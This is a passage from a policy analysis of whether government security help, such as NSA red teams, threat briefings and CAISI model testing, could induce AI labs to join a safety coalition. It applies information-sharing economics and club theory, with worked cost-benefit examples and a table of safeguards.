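Economists have studied why such exchanges often disappoint. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Each firm tries to minimise

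expected cost = chance of a breach × loss + its own spending.

A firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more on security and as its partner shares more of what it has learned. When both share, each usually spends less, and never more, because it gets some protection free. This leaves both better off, though not always safer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm with 100 at stake spends 1.70 on its own and has a 0.185 per cent chance of a breach. With its partner's information it spends 1.56 and that chance rises to 0.194 per cent, but its total expected cost still falls from about 1.89 to 1.75.

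A lab might respond to agency help in the same way, by trimming its own security budget. The lab would gain, but the public would be no better protected against a theft and might be less protected. A coalition could prevent this by setting a minimum security level for its members, but this would raise R.

Gordon and colleagues also found that if each firm can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything, even though sharing information costs nothing in their model. A firm that receives good information spends less on its own security, and so has less to offer in return. They suggest that an outside body could charge each firm for the losses that the others suffer, minus a fixed rebate, so that each has a reason to protect the rest.

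That would be hard to arrange among AI labs, which would have to let the outside body verify how much a theft had harmed them. The model also assumes that a firm does not profit when another is breached, but a lab might gain customers after a rival's breach. An intelligence agency doesn't compete for customers, so it lacks that reason to withhold information, although it may still do so to protect its sources. This gives agency help an advantage over a purely private exchange.

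### Security help as a club

The economist James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) is about goods that people can share but can also keep others from using. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) quotes his remark that "few, if any" goods are completely collective. In a typical example, a swimming pool, each new member reduces everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club should stop admitting people when the crowding outweighs the saving.

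Each lab gets less of some kinds of security help as more labs join. A government red team can test only one lab's network at a time, and these teams are already short of staff. If two teams were available and each test took eight months, as CISA's did, six member labs could each be tested every two years. With ten members, each lab would wait 40 months between tests, and its network might have changed completely by then.

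This is a problem for a safety coalition, which wants every developer to join. Each new member makes the red-teaming offer a little worse for everybody, unless the government hires more testers. Adding members affects threat briefings much less, since an analyst who has written a tearline for six labs can send it to ten. But each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak, and the agency may include less detail as the list grows.

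Buchanan's clubs also need a way to exclude non-members. VandeHei reports that in December 2026, after months of private talks between the government and the labs about AI and encryption, the NSA published a warning and then guidelines for companies. The three labs that had told the government about their progress were all pleased with this. Public guidelines may protect many companies, but they don't give a lab that has stayed out of a partnership a reason to join, because it can download them anyway.

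A coalition could also run its own club, in which members fund a shared red team, perhaps staffed by former government testers, and pool their reports of attempted break-ins. Members would avoid most of the drawbacks of working with an intelligence agency, and the coalition could exclude holdouts without a government's permission. The red team alone would be a weak inducement, because a holdout could hire its own testers. The pooled reports would be more attractive, because holdouts couldn't buy them elsewhere. But members would have to trust competitors, rather than the state, with embarrassing details, and some labs might like that even less.

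### Whether the holdouts are the wariest labs

If the labs that avoid safety rules are also the ones that most distrust intelligence agencies, an offer of security help will be least effective with the labs a coalition most needs to recruit. Suppose the help is worth $100 million to each of four holdouts, and following the rules would cost each $50 million. Working with the agencies would add costs of $20 million, $40 million, $60 million and $90 million respectively. The first two labs would join because the help is still worth more to them than the rules cost, but the same offer wouldn't bring in the other two.

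Holdouts aren't necessarily warier of intelligence agencies than other labs at the start. Joining the coalition involves no contact with an agency until someone offers help, so a lab stays out because of the coalition's rules. Holdouts would be warier only if labs that dislike the rules also tend to distrust the NSA. That might be true of a company whose founders dislike government in general, or of one based outside the United States. A foreign lab would also struggle to explain to its own government why the NSA was testing its network, and the agency might not offer to do so in the first place.

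V is small for developers of open-weight models, whatever they think of the agencies, because nobody needs to steal weights that are already public. These companies could still lose unreleased models, research or customers' data. The White House wants American open-weight models to spread around the world, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). But Nolan found some people worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models because the voluntary testing leaves open-weight ones out. A coalition might attract open-weight developers more by giving them a recognised seal of approval than by offering protection from theft.

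The selection problem disappears when a holdout objects to the rules but not to working with the government. For example, a lab that sells widely to the military might fear that safety rules will slow it down. Its added costs might be only $20 million, because it has staff with security clearances and its customers already know that it works for the government. If the help were worth $100 million to it, the remaining $80 million would easily cover the $50 million cost of following the rules. But a lab with close government ties may already be getting much of the help, which would make the offer worth less to it.

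A lab can also be at odds with the government and still accept safety rules. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still fighting its supply-chain designation in June 2026. Yet it had been letting government evaluators test its models since 2024, and it signed the White House accord that September. A coalition would not have needed to offer Anthropic security help to bring it in, and one that made every member work with the NSA might even drive such a lab out.

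### What the labs have done so far

PYMNTS reported that five labs have accepted model testing by the civilian centre CAISI, three of them in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials aren't blocking releases, but that their reviews could affect how and when a model reaches the public. The labs evidently thought this acceptable.

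The labs' choice to accept testing by a civilian agency fits the model, because such testing has few added drawbacks. But this is weak evidence, since a lab might agree to testing to please the White House or avoid stricter rules. It also shows little about whether labs would accept help with network security, where the testers would see far more.

The labs' requests in 2025 are slightly better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for faster clearances, but neither is known to have asked for a government red team in its network, the kind of help that would reveal the most about them. This is roughly what one would expect if they were weighing the benefits of each kind of help against its drawbacks.

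No lab is publicly known to have declined security help. This proves very little, because a refusal would probably stay private. Neither the lab nor the agency would have much reason to publicize it.

The accord is harder to fit into the model. The June memorandum offered security help to any willing company, so that help can't have been why six companies signed the accord's common commitments. Wanting to stay on good terms with the president, or to avoid regulation, may have mattered more. Microsoft lets CAISI test its models but didn't sign, while Meta signed even though it wasn't one of the five labs that had testing agreements that spring. With so few companies this could be chance, but it suggests that labs decide separately whether to work with government testers and whether to accept shared rules.

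### Which safeguards help, and which weaken the offer

Some safeguards reduce both the added costs and the value of the help. A safeguard makes the offer more attractive only if it reduces the costs by more than it reduces that value.

| Safeguard | Added cost it lowers | Effect on the value of the help |
|---|---|---|
| Purple-team test with agreed limits | Visibility | Falls, because the defenders know that the test is happening |
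| Testing by a civilian agency | Visibility and reputation | Falls if the testers know less about foreign services' methods |
| Tearlines in place of classified reports | Staffing | Falls most for warnings that depend on a secret source |
| Staff checks without a clearance | Staffing | May rise, because the checks could cover foreign staff |
| Publishing the terms of the partnership | Reputation | Little change |
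| Keeping security contacts apart from government sales | Compulsion | Little change |
| A promise not to use findings to justify orders | Compulsion | Little change, if the agency keeps its word |

The last four look like the best places to start, since they would reduce the lab's protection little, if at all. However, staff checks without a clearance would need new legal authority, and a lab would find it hard to enforce the promise about orders. A lab could publish the terms and keep sales staff out of security meetings largely on its own, if the agency agreed to publication.

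Testing by a civilian agency is a less reliable safeguard than it looked a year ago. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, which is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says this raised concerns about the centre's independence. A lab that chose CAISI to keep its secrets from the rest of the government would have to consider whether other officials were seeing its results.

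The most useful change may be to let members choose which help they take. Suppose that briefings and staff checks account for $30 million of the benefit in the example and $5 million of the added costs, and that a network test accounts for the remaining $70 million of benefit and $75 million of costs. A lab that had to take everything would gain $20 million, while one that could decline the test would gain $25 million. A right to decline also protects members like Anthropic, which might be willing to follow the rules but not to work with the agency.

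That is still less than the $50 million that the rules cost, so the coalition would have to make the network test more attractive. If agreed limits cut the test's added costs to $35 million and its value to $65 million, the lab would gain $30 million from the test and $55 million in all, so it would join. If tighter limits cut the test's value to $55 million with the same added costs, the total gain would be $45 million and the lab would stay out.
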